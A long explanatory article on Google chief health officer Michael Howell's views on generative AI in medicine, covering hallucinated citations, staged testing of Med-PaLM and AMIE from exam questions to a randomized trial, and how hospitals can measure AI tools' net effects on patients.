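# Michael Howell of Google on testing and using generative AI in medical care

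## Who Howell is and what he says is new about generative AI

Michael Howell is an intensive care physician who has been Google's chief health officer since August 2025. He speaks and writes about how medicine should adopt generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or sound in response to a request. He thinks these systems should enter care roughly as a new drug or procedure does, with testing first, then supervised use, and measurement of what happens to patients. He holds this view because he believes today's systems differ from earlier medical software in both their abilities and their risks.

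### From intensive care to Google

Howell worked in intensive care from 1995 to 2017, including his training, he said in *Artificial Intelligence and the Physician of Tomorrow*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Doctor's Art. His first job after training was overseeing quality and safety for nine adult intensive care units at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, he said in *What AI’s Rapid Progress Means for Healthcare and Health Information*, a 2023 episode of Osmosis' podcast Raise the Line. He later became chief quality officer at University of Chicago Medicine. He also wrote a textbook on healthcare delivery science, the study of how care works in practice rather than how a treatment performs in theory. The work left him wary of anything that seems obviously correct, such as his example of tight blood sugar control in intensive care.

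Howell's first experience with machine learning was a failure. Around 2010 he supervised MIT doctoral students who tried to run neural networks (programs that adjust many internal numbers until their outputs match a set of examples) on complete electronic health records. The result, he told The Doctor's Art, was "so bad, I shut down machine learning work in my lab" for five years. Research with a Google team that had got the method to work on health data brought him back. In October 2017 he joined the Google group that invents new kinds of machine learning, at first with no staff.

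Google dismantled Google Health as a formal unit in 2021 and spread its work across search, cloud computing and consumer devices, according to Axios' *Google exec lays out dispersed health strategy* (2024). Howell's clinical team therefore works on products that other teams run. He told the medical journal JAMA in 2023 that the team is made up of doctors, nurses, psychologists and health economists who work alongside engineers as they develop a product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Two Physician Leaders Look at the Dangers of Clinical AI* (2023). The team also runs studies on human volunteers because a few Google products are regulated medical devices.

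Howell was chief clinical officer for most of the period when he set out his views, and Google Health also listed him as deputy chief health officer. He reported to Karen DeSalvo, a former federal health official and Google's first chief health officer. She named him as her successor when she announced her retirement (Fierce Healthcare, *Karen DeSalvo, Google's first chief health officer and former Obama healthcare official*). Her last day was August 1, and a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Google would keep the clinical team but leave Howell's old post empty.

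Howell has a financial interest in the subject. At the start of his slides for a July 2024 talk, *the history of artificial intelligence … and diagnosis?* (Howell, 2024), he discloses that he works for Google and owns shares in its parent company, Alphabet.

### Where he has set out his views

Much of the record consists of conversations. JAMA's editor in chief, Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, interviewed Howell twice. The first interview appeared online on September 20, 2023 (JAMA Medical News, 2023), and in print that October as *Google Health's Chief Clinical Officer Talks About Incorporating AI* (2023). The second, on the podcast JAMA Clinical Reviews in 2024, dealt with the different kinds of AI. A trade-press interview from late 2023 (Hagen, *Q&A*) was largely about regulation and the speed of progress. Conference programs list him on a panel of health leaders at the electronics fair CES (CES,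 *Michael Howell*) and in a workshop on the integrity of health information (World Health Summit, *Michael Howell*). He also co-wrote with many others a JAMA Summit report on AI, *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025).

The Check Up, which Google (2026) describes as its annual health event, is the most public of these stages. DeSalvo introduced it in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Google Health's list of recordings. Howell appeared in the 2021 edition with three Google colleagues, in a segment on products and online tools that help people navigate a health problem. He gave the introduction on March 17, 2026, in New York.

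Howell said of AI in health care that day, "It's no longer just about the future. It's about right now," according to HLTH's *Google Expands AI Healthcare Tools and Integrates Medical Records into Fitbit* (2026). Later in the program, he discussed rural care and the training of clinicians with two health leaders from Arkansas, Claude Pirtle of the Heartland Whole Health Institute and Sharmila Makhija, dean of the Alice L. Walton School of Medicine. Pirtle said Arkansas ranked 46th among US states for obesity and 44th for hypertension, according to PPC Land's *One billion health questions a day*. The same day, Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, committed $10 million to organizations that are rethinking clinical education for the AI era, beginning with the Council of Medical Specialty Societies and the American Academy of Nursing.

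"Right now" overstated how far along the Arkansas plan was. HLTH reported that Google was exploring partnerships to develop AI-driven models of rural care. The medical school had enrolled its first 48 students only the summer before.

### Three epochs

Howell's fullest account of what has changed is "Three epochs of artificial intelligence in healthcare", a short JAMA article from January 2024 that he wrote with DeSalvo and their Google colleague Greg Corrado. It sorts medical AI into three generations by how each one learns. In his 2024 slides, Howell illustrates the difference with the puzzle of telling whether a picture shows a puppy or a muffin.

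In AI 1.0 a person writes the rules, for example that a puppy has four legs, two ears, one tail and fur, while a muffin has none of these. The medical versions date from the 1970s and 1980s. MYCIN gave advice on infections, using rules of the form "if the bacterium has this property, do that". INTERNIST-I attempted diagnosis across internal medicine. On 19 difficult published cases it did about as well as the hospital's own clinicians and worse than the experts who discussed the cases in print, and its evaluators judged it too unreliable for clinical use. It could not reason about anatomy or the order of events, and it could not explain its conclusions. Howell told The Doctor's Art that the whole approach could do amazing things and was "brutal in practice". The characteristic risk is a case that the rule's author did not foresee, such as a puppy photographed from the front with its tail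 hidden. Hospitals still use this technology in order sets that branch from one if-then question to the next.

AI 2.0 is deep learning, which Howell places roughly between 2011 and 2022. Engineers show a neural network many labeled pictures, and it learns which patterns matter, so no one has to describe a puppy to it. Given a new picture, it outputs probabilities, such as 99% muffin and 1% puppy. Google's best-known medical example detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Howell says it does so as well as a board-certified US ophthalmologist, but the system can do only that task. He estimates that moving from breast cancer to lung cancer takes a new dataset and 20 to 40 engineers working for a year.

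A network that learns from past cases carries a different risk, because it also learns what was wrong with them. Howell co-wrote "Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity" (2018). Its abstract, on Google Research's page *Michael D. Howell, MD MPH*, warns that a model trained on historical records can harm a group of patients or exclude them from its benefits, because the records reflect the unequal care those patients received.

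AI 3.0 is the era of foundation models, large neural networks that are trained once on an enormous body of material and can then be used for many different tasks. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which learns from text to predict what comes next. Most large language models use the transformer, a network design that Google published in 2017 (Howell said 2018 on The Doctor's Art). In the puppy exercise, the model is trained on a huge number of documents, and then someone asks it to explain how a puppy differs from a muffin.

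Howell considers generative AI new because users can easily change the task it performs. A user can ask a chatbot for likely interview questions, then for an answer to the fourth one, then for that answer as a poem. Each request takes only a sentence but would have required a separate engineering project in the deep learning years. The JAMA abstract gives a clinical example in which a doctor asks the same model for a note to a consulting specialist and then for one that the patient's mother can read, and gets two very different documents.

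### How a model invents a citation

The risk that Howell ties most closely to AI 3.0 is hallucination, in which the AI generates false statements that sound fluent and confident. His standard example is a medical reference that does not exist, and he explained it the same way in 2023 and 2025.

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing at each step which tokens would plausibly follow the text so far. Suppose it is writing about a drug and reaches a point where a medical author would normally cite a study. Because its training text included many citations, it can produce one in the usual form: surnames, a title in a certain style, a journal, a year and page numbers. Howell described the output to JAMA, in an interview quoted by Healthcare Innovation, as "words that are plausible for a medical journal citation." The model doesn't check PubMed,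 the index where a doctor would look up the paper, as part of this process. It generates real and invented references the same way, so they look alike on the page.

By 2025 Howell was describing a standard fix for citations to papers that don't exist. Developers train the model to detect when a citation is needed, and the system then retrieves one from PubMed or a similar source. This gives much less protection against wrong descriptions of real papers, which a busy reader is also less likely to catch.

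Howell connects the problem to automation bias, people's tendency to trust whatever a machine produces. He thinks the danger grows when the machine sounds like a person, which earlier systems such as INTERNIST-I did not.

### What breadth does to a safety test

A retinal screening system does one task, so a good study of that task in the right patients covers nearly everything the system will do. A language model can do many tasks, and a study of how well it answers exam questions does not establish how well it summarizes a chart or advises a worried parent. Its makers cannot list all its uses in advance, because users create new ones by typing new requests.

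Even before generative AI, Howell's research showed how much accuracy can vary from one task to the next. "Scalable and accurate deep learning for electronic health records" (2018), another paper in the Google Research list, used the records of 216,221 hospital patients to predict several outcomes. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect, predictions of death in hospital scored 0.93 to 0.94, while predictions of an unplanned return within 30 days, from the same kind of records, scored only 0.75 to 0.76.

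More recently, *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reported that a Google agent built for personal health questions outperformed Gemini, the company's general model, on those tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries. A hospital that looked only at the ranking would have missed the safety gaps, which it most needed to know about.

Howell told JAMA in 2023 that when developers update a model to improve it in one area, it sometimes gets worse in others. He compared this to his own career, saying that the longer he worked in intensive care, the worse he would have been as a primary care doctor. If he is right, a test result applies only to the version and use that were tested, and it may no longer hold after an update. A single test is still useful, because a model that fails basic medical questions is probably unfit for harder work. But passing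 them is much weaker evidence of fitness than passing a test would be for a retinal scanner.

### How well the scheme holds up

"Three epochs" concedes that any such heuristic "omits details and loses nuance", and the boundaries do blur. Howell's own slides place IBM's Watson, the system that played the quiz show Jeopardy!, between the first and second epochs because it combined more than 100 techniques. "Epoch" is also a slightly misleading word for things that coexist, since some hospitals that have bought chatbots still run rule-based order sets. The transformer is itself a deep neural network, so the line between 2.0 and 3.0 is one between narrow and general use. Howell drew it that way on Raise the Line in 2023, when he contrasted "task-centered" AI with "generalist" AI. That is probably the more useful distinction for someone deciding what to test.

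Howell said of generative AI in 2025, "At its heart it's a next word prediction engine." That description helps explain why models invent citations, but it can also wrongly suggest a limit on what they can do. Howell himself added several qualifications in the same interview. Developers use feedback to change which tokens a model favors, so it no longer simply continues text in the most likely way. Models also do better on a number of tasks when they get more computing time before they answer, or when they first write a plan and then carry it out. Next-word prediction describes the form of a model's output. A correct diagnosis is a string of tokens too, and whether a model can produce one reliably has to be tested.

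Another objection is that the scheme locates risk in the wrong place. In the 2023 JAMA interview, Howell mentioned prior authorization, the insurer's approval that many treatments require, as a chore that AI might take over from clinicians. Evan Thornburg, a bioethicist, responded in *AI Health Enthusiasts Often Dream of Electric Sheep* by pointing to insurers' own use of algorithms. A lawsuit accuses UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to deny extended stays in nursing facilities, and the complaint puts its error rate at 90%. That is an allegation, and it is little evidence about generative AI in particular, but the objection is fair. Who uses the algorithm and for what purpose matters more to the patient in such a case than which epoch it belongs to, and a classification by learning method doesn't capture either.

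The scheme is also starting to become outdated. It describes AI 3.0 by what the models produce, and its examples are notes and answers for someone to read. In November 2026 Google launched a health care platform built on agents, systems that carry out tasks through other software. The platform automates both clinical and administrative work and connects to outside tools, according to Hughes (2026) in *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare*. A doctor can check an invented citation before relying on it, but an agent that makes a similar mistake partway through a task may have already taken the next step before anyone checks.

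## Testing AI before it treats patients

A generative model has more uses than anyone can examine, so Howell wants developers to test the important ones in a "safe testing harness", a setting where mistakes cannot hurt patients. His caution comes partly from intensive care, where doctors used to thread a Swan-Ganz catheter, which measures pressures in and near the heart, into many patients in shock because they expected more information to help. He told The Doctor's Art that the information often didn't help, and that the catheter exposed patients to risk and expense.

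Google has tested its own medical AI in four stages. The first three used licensing-exam questions, conversations with actors playing patients, and chats with real patients while physicians stood by. Howell described these three to the trade publication Modern Healthcare, according to the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI*. The fourth stage is a nationwide randomized trial.

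### Exam questions and written answers

The first stage used a benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to score AI systems. The questions were multiple choice, in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google trained its general language model, PaLM, further on medical questions and called the result Med-PaLM. Howell told Osmosis in August 2023 that other teams had gained a few points a year and reached about 50%. He put Google's score at about 67% in December 2022, when roughly 60% counted as a pass, and about 85% in May 2023. The published figures were 67.6% and 86.5%.

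Newer models have surpassed those scores. Google's Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on the same kind of questions in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 96% in 2025. That leaves little room for improvement, and some of the questions are faulty. Clinicians who rechecked the questions for the Med-Gemini paper judged about 7% of them unfit for use because they lacked key information, had a wrong answer key or allowed more than one defensible answer. A hospital choosing between two current models would learn almost nothing from their exam scores.

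Google also tested the model's written answers to questions that people type into its search engine, such as whether incontinence can be cured or what diet suits rosacea, a skin condition. Doctors answered the same questions, and other physicians compared the two sets of answers on points such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and signs of bias. In December 2022 the raters slightly preferred the doctors' answers on many of these points. By May 2023, Howell said, they overwhelmingly preferred the model's answers on eight of nine points.

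Howell didn't think this made the model ready for care. He pointed out that no one would let a medical student practice alone just for passing the licensing exam. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and lists the correct answer among the options, but a patient may leave out an important fact, and the doctor has to know to ask for it. The written answers don't test the model's ability to ask for missing facts either, since it replies to each question only once, with no information about who asked.

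### Actors who play patients

Medical schools use a simulated-patient examination, or OSCE, to test how well students question patients. Trained actors play the patients, and students are graded on the whole encounter. Google used the same format to test AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, its research system for medical conversation.

Tu, Schaekermann, Palepu and colleagues published the main study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, in Nature in 2025. Actors worked through 159 cases by text chat, doing each case once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists graded the conversations and the lists of possible diagnoses, and the actors graded how each side had treated them. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and it was rated higher on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures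 and 25 of the actors' 26. Press reports based on the 2024 preprint, such as PYMNTS's *Google Claims Healthcare AI More Empathetic, Accurate Than Real-Life Doctors*, give 149 cases and 28 of 32 measures.

Howell told The Doctor's Art that the patients preferred the model on "something like seven of eight dimensions". He was speaking from memory, and his figure matches neither version of the paper. The published margin is wider.

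The text chat is a bigger problem for the comparison. This version of AMIE could work only by text, but doctors normally see or at least hear their patients, and few have much practice at taking a history by typing. Alan Karthikesalingam, one of the Google researchers who led the project, acknowledged that the format could have hurt the doctors' performance, according to Mammoth Times. The study is good evidence that AMIE does better than doctors at text consultations with actors, but weaker evidence about medical consultations in general. In August, Palepu (2026) announced in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* that Google had moved on to video, still in simulated settings.

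Actors are also easier than patients in some ways. An actor follows a script with a known diagnosis and a fixed reason for the visit. When Google and a Boston hospital later tried AMIE on real patients, two chats had to end early because the patient wanted to talk about something other than the complaint in the chart.

### Real patients, with a doctor watching

That trial took place between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where Howell once oversaw intensive care quality. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues released the results in March 2026 as a preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, and The Lancet published the study in October.

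Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE kept a running summary of the case, a working list of diagnoses and a list of questions still to ask. At the end, it told the patient which diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. An internal medicine physician watched every chat live through screen sharing and could stop it if someone was at risk of harm, if the chat caused serious distress or might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterward the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The patient's doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

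Howell told Modern Healthcare that 120 patients chatted with the AI, but the paper lists 100 completed chats. His figure probably comes from the consent forms, since 140 people agreed by phone and 20 of them never completed the form. Of the remaining 120, six missed their session, 114 began a chat, 100 finished, and 98 also saw their doctor. Most of the results concern those 98.

The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats on safety grounds, which is encouraging, but 100 chats are too few to rule out a fairly common problem. If 3% of chats needed to be stopped, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The patients were also a selected group. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone the clinic's staff thought needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognizes an emergency. Patients needed a laptop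 or desktop computer, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care population.

Some chats had problems even though none were stopped. In the preprint, supervising physicians made remarks to three patients, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The Lancet version reports one hallucination and five chats in which a physician added clinical information, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. A doctor later rated another chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious. None of these problems met the threshold for stopping a chat, so the number of stops is a rather blunt measure of safety.

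### How good the diagnoses were

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven candidates included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 75% of cases and came first in 56%. In *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk*, Campbell (2026) misread the 90% figure as how often the AI got the diagnosis right. A list of seven possibilities can help a doctor prepare for a visit, but a patient reading it alone would still have to work out which one to worry about.

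The 90% figure is also somewhat circular. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reviewers relied on the judgment of the treating clinicians, and the urgent care doctor may have read AMIE's list before making a diagnosis. AMIE did only slightly worse in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, so circularity cannot explain most of the result.

The researchers then compared AMIE with the patients' own doctors. They put both sets of diagnoses and treatment plans in the same format and cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the same length. Physicians graded them without knowing the source. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

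This comparison was fairer than the text-only exam because the doctors worked as they normally do, but they still had more information than AMIE. They could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's own summary, while AMIE had only the chat. With less information, AMIE kept more diagnoses open, and a longer list tends to lead to more tests. Brodeur and colleagues think this partly explains the gap in cost and practicality. Finding no significant difference in a study of 98 patients also doesn't show that AMIE and the doctors are equally good.

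The doctors' lead on cost and practicality is the clearest example of a result from a real clinic that the simulations had missed. In June 2026 Google published another test with actors, which covered treatment planning over several visits. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reported that the 21 doctors did not outperform AMIE in any area, and Google reported that AMIE's plans were more precise and closer to guidelines. But actors never have to pay for a scan or take a day off work to have it, so a simulated exam may be a poor test of whether a plan is practical.

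### What happened to trust

Patients filled in a standard questionnaire on attitudes toward AI before the chat, after it and after the doctor's visit. Their attitudes improved after the chat and stayed at the higher level. The questionnaire covers AI in general, though. Patients also answered it the second time just after a physician had reviewed the chat with them and corrected any mistakes, so some of the improvement may be due to the physician.

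Patients were more guarded about AMIE itself. Most would have been happy to use it again, but fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Those ratings were consistently worse than the ones actors had given in simulations, perhaps partly because actors have no private medical history to protect.

Doctors were fairly positive about the transcripts when they had time to read them. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, the doctor had not managed to read the transcript before the visit. In the other 44, doctors called it helpful for preparation 75% of the time and said they trusted the information 64% of the time. Some told interviewers that patients arrived better organized, which left more time for counseling.

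Google's post of October 8, by Schaekermann (2026), is titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The interviews make that worth investigating, but every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no group with ordinary visits to compare against and no way to tell whether the relationship improved. The researchers were more careful in The Lancet, writing that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

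### The randomized trial

A randomized trial provides the missing comparison by assigning people to different kinds of care by chance. On February 3, 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced one with Included Health, a US telemedicine provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The trial is designed to recruit consenting patients across the country and compare Google's conversational AI with standard practice in virtual care. It still needed an ethics board's approval when it was announced. By June, Google had reported launching it.

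The announcement leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the trial, including the number of patients, the main outcome and how closely clinicians will supervise the AI. The choice of outcome matters most, because even a large, well-randomized trial can measure only whether visits became shorter or patients were satisfied.

*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a Chinese trial of a similar idea. Researchers at two centers randomized 2,138 people to test PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history and writes a report before a specialist visit. Visits averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes without it, and patients who used it found communication easier. They also spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so it saved time for doctors but not for patients. The results are useful for a crowded clinic,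 but they don't establish whether patients got better diagnoses or recovered sooner.

Howell's best-known remark about such trials was a response to a thought experiment on The Doctor's Art in 2025. Emergency departments across a city would randomly assign patients to a human or a bot, the bot would give the first orders for treatment, and researchers would compare survival two years later. Howell said medicine was "a long way from even being able to approach" such a study, but in the same answer he called repeated randomized trials "core to the modern practice of medicine" and said AI should be no exception. The Included Health study, launched a year later, is much more modest, so it doesn't contradict him.

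Google's testing differs from drug testing in one respect. A drug that reaches a large trial is normally the same compound that passed the smaller ones, but Google tested different systems at different stages. Med-PaLM took the exam questions, and an early AMIE that Google had trained on simulated conversations was tested with the actors. The clinic's AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no extra medical training, under detailed instructions. Partway through the clinic's safety study, after 50 chats, the researchers switched AMIE to a faster model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because replies were taking too long. They expected little loss of quality, but Howell warns that an update can make a model worse at some tasks.

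The system in the Included Health trial also draws on other research, including work on the personal health agent whose safety gaps Diaz reported. The earlier stages are a reason to think the trial is worth running, but they are weaker evidence of how this particular system will perform.

### What outside researchers look for

Google designed or helped design all four stages. Alphabet paid for the clinic study, many of the researchers were Google employees, and the paper thanks Howell for his support. As precautions, the team registered its main measures in advance, hid the source of each plan from the graders and left live supervision to hospital physicians. Even so, Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the health service needs larger, independent studies before it adopts such tools, including evidence that they improve patient outcomes.

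Outsiders cannot simply repeat the study, because Google has not released AMIE's code or instructions, but they can test the public models it is built on. Researchers at Dartmouth drew on more than 146,000 real conversations to have six language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, draft replies to patients' messages for a doctor to review. The drafts could make doctors sound more empathetic but tended toward overdiagnosis and overtreatment, according to NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026). AMIE does a different task, but this tendency is consistent with the Boston finding that AMIE's plans were less cost-effective than the doctors'.

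The Stanford-led NOHARM study, which Wu and colleagues released in 2025 as *First, Do NOHARM*, directly tested AI models for dangerous advice. It used 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for help. Specialists rated how much good or harm would come from each of more than 4,000 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The researchers then checked which actions 31 AI models recommended and which they left out. The worst model gave potentially severely harmful advice in about 22% of cases. Scores on existing benchmarks correlated only moderately with safety (0.61 to 0.64), so a model that scores well on them may still give unsafe advice.

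About three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. A physician watching a chat will probably notice a false statement more easily than a missing recommendation. In the Boston study the supervisors had even less chance to catch such an error, because AMIE's full treatment plans went only to the researchers. No supervisor stopped a chat for safety reasons, but this is evidence only about AMIE's conversations. The evidence on its plans comes from physicians who graded them on paper.

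The best models in NOHARM scored about 10 percentage points higher on safety than the generalist physicians who worked on the same cases, so the results don't show that patients would be safer without AI. Because NOHARM used written cases, it could measure how dangerous a recommendation would be, but not how often a doctor would catch it or a patient would act on it.

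## Bringing AI into hospitals and checking what it does

A written test can show that a model gives bad advice, but whether the advice harms anyone depends on who reads it, how rushed they are and what they do next. Howell told The Doctor's Art that any technology is only "one component of a complex adaptive system". The parts of such a system respond to one another, so people can't always predict what a change will do. He therefore wants hospitals to check each new tool for unintended effects.

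### Changes that seemed obviously correct

Howell thinks the riskiest time in health care is when something seems obviously correct. Two of his examples come from intensive care, and the trials mostly support him.

Doctors had used the Swan-Ganz catheter for decades before anyone ran large trials of it. In 2003 Richard and colleagues published a French trial of 676 patients with shock, severe lung failure or both. After 28 days, 59.4% of those who got the catheter had died, against 61.0% of those who didn't, a difference easily explained by chance. PAC-Man, a 2005 British trial of 1,041 intensive care patients, also found no benefit, and inserting the catheter caused complications in about 10% of patients. Howell is right that the extra information from the catheter did not save lives on average, but these trials don't show that it increased deaths either.

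The blood sugar example is more worrying because the first big trial was a success. Van den Berghe and colleagues reported in 2001 that strict blood sugar control with insulin cut deaths in a Belgian surgical intensive care unit from 8.0% to 4.6%, and many hospitals adopted the practice. NICE-SUGAR (2009), a trial of 6,104 patients in several countries, then found that 27.5% of patients under strict control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the others, or about one extra death for every 38 patients treated. Severe low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the strict group and 0.5% of the other.

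Howell presented strict blood sugar control as a treatment for patients with diabetes, but about four-fifths of the NICE-SUGAR patients did not have diabetes. He said the practice may have caused thousands of deaths, though he noted that this is debated. The number depends on how many patients hospitals actually treated so strictly. TGC-Fast, a 2023 trial of 9,230 patients, used a different feeding policy and a computer algorithm to set the insulin dose. Severe low blood sugar was rare, and strict control had no detectable effect on deaths. How a hospital carries out a treatment can matter as much as the treatment itself, which is the central idea of healthcare delivery science.

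Howell also told Osmosis a story about how much mundane details can matter to patients. At Beth Israel Deaconess, he wanted patients with septic shock, a life-threatening infection, to get antibiotics sooner, but telling people to hurry hadn't worked. Staff agreed that the pharmacy took too long to approve orders. He sent a project manager to follow an order from the bedside, and she found that approval took about two minutes. The delay was in the basement, where the label printer faced away from the technician, who couldn't see when a label had come out.

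She turned the printer 90 degrees and had the unit stock the nine most commonly used antibiotics that keep well. Howell says the improvement was dramatic and that turning the printer probably saved more lives than he did in his whole career. He gave no figures, and because she made two changes, the improvement can't all be attributed to turning the printer. The story is better evidence for the value of watching how work is done, since the people who did this work every day agreed on the wrong cause.

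### Where Howell would start

Howell wants clinicians to try AI early. He told Hagen in December 2023 that people don't understand a new technology until they have used it themselves. HealthExec's *Google clinical guru on generative AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that change should happen "with clinicians, not to clinicians". The printer story suggests that a pilot also needs an observer, because users' opinions can be wrong.

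Howell proposes using AI first in work away from the point of care. In 2023 he expected hospitals to begin with search and administrative tasks and extend AI into clinical areas later. His example was the Mayo Clinic, which was using Google's search tools to find and summarize information in its own protected files. A year later, *Generative artificial intelligence, patient safety and healthcare quality* listed "early wins" such as prior authorization and surgeons' operative notes. Howell also suggested quality reporting, which by one estimate costs a single institution $5.6 million a year, and rewriting a 30-page guideline at a sixth-grade reading level.

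Others recommend a similar order. Jalilian, McDuff and Kadambi (2024), in *The Potential and Perils of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Quality Improvement*, expected the first uses to be narrow and low-risk. Aashima Gupta, who leads health care strategy at Google Cloud, advised smaller providers to start with pilots on routine processes, according to Tech Edition's *Google outlines the future of healthcare with AI supporting clinicians and patients*.

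Help with diagnosis comes later in Howell's plan. He compares it to a nurse who taps a doctor on the shoulder and asks whether the doctor really meant to do that. An AI could question a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early, and it doesn't get tired. But his review notes that many diagnostic errors start with a poor history or physical examination, which AI is unlikely to fix. He writes that "we don't know" is in some ways the correct answer to whether AI will improve quality and safety at all.

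Administrative work isn't always low in risk, which is a problem for this order. Howell tells the printer story to show that fixing an administrative problem can save lives, but by the same reasoning an administrative mistake can kill patients. If an AI summary leaves out a patient's blood thinner, the next surgeon may not know to stop it. Starting with paperwork is sensible only if the hospital also checks that work for harm.

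### Measuring the net effect

An outcome measure records what happens to patients, such as deaths, complications or delayed diagnoses. Hospitals use a balancing measure to check whether changing one part of care causes unintended harm elsewhere. Howell credits the idea of balancing measures to Don Berwick and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, the nonprofit Berwick co-founded, and compares using them to looking for a drug's off-target effects.

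Howell also warns against dismissing a measure because it sounds financial. Hospital managers track how quickly patients move through the building partly because it affects income. But when patients can't leave the wards, emergency patients can't get in, and he talks of having to do CPR in the waiting room.

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital tests an AI tool that listens to visits and drafts the notes. It randomly assigns 10,000 visits to the tool and 10,000 to ordinary note-writing. The tool cuts the time per note from 10 minutes to 7, including corrections, which frees 500 hours. But doctors overlook some of its mistakes, and 160 notes in the tool's group have a serious error, such as a wrong dose, compared with 100 in the other group. One in ten of these errors harms a patient.

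The net effect depends on how the hospital uses the 500 hours. Suppose 40 patients per 10,000 visits normally come to harm because nobody acts on an abnormal test result in time. That number falls to 25 if doctors spend the hours checking results, but stays at 40 if the hospital books more appointments instead.

| Invented figures, per 10,000 visits | No tool | Tool, hours spent on test results | Tool, hours spent on more visits |
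|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per note | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Notes with a serious error | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Patients harmed by a note error | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Patients harmed by a late response to a test | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Total patients harmed | 50 | 41 | 56 |

The outcome measure here is the total number of patients harmed, and the balancing measure is the number of notes with serious errors. A hospital that tracked only minutes per note or only errors could not distinguish the two cases, because the time saved and the number of serious errors are the same in both.

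Harm is also much harder to measure than time. With 10,000 visits in each group, the rise in note errors would stand out clearly from chance, but none of the differences in harm would. To have a good chance of confirming the increase from 10 harmed patients to 16, the hospital would need nearly 60,000 visits in each group. A count of errors is therefore a useful early warning, provided someone compares a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, since doctors can't report errors they overlooked.

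It also helps to record where each error began, because a microphone that picks up the wrong word needs a different fix from a model that adds a made-up symptom. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* sorts errors by whether they arise at the system's input or its output. The scheme's developers tried it on an AI note-taker.

### Do doctors and AI do better together?

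Howell says AI will assist clinicians, as accounting software assists accountants, and won't replace them. In 2023 he told Hagen that teams of clinicians and AI do better than either alone because they have different strengths, and that "we have good science on that."

He was talking mainly about pathology, where he had evidence. In a 2018 Google study by Steiner and colleagues, six pathologists looked for breast cancer in 70 slides of lymph nodes. Pathologists using an AI were more accurate than either the pathologists or the AI alone, and they found 91% of very small tumor deposits, up from 83% without it.

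The claim holds up less well for language models. Howell's review cites another Google study, later published in Nature as *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff and colleagues, 2025), as a sign that AI can help with hard diagnoses. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult published cases. Their lists of ten possible diagnoses included the right one 36.1% of the time unaided, 44.4% with search tools and 51.7% with the model. The model helped the doctors, but its own lists included the right diagnosis more often than theirs did, 59.1% of the time.

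Goh and colleagues found much the same in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases using either their usual references alone or those references plus OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which is no clear difference. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

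Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined 106 experiments from many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, but worsen them when the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. Relatively few of the experiments involved creating content, but this result fits Howell's advice to start with drafting and leave diagnosis for later.

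A written case gives the doctor and the model the same information. In a clinic, the doctor can also examine the patient and may have known them for years, which probably helps explain why doctors did better than AMIE on the practicality and cost of their plans. Howell's claim may be true in clinics, but the studies on written cases give it little support, and models have improved a lot since GPT-4.

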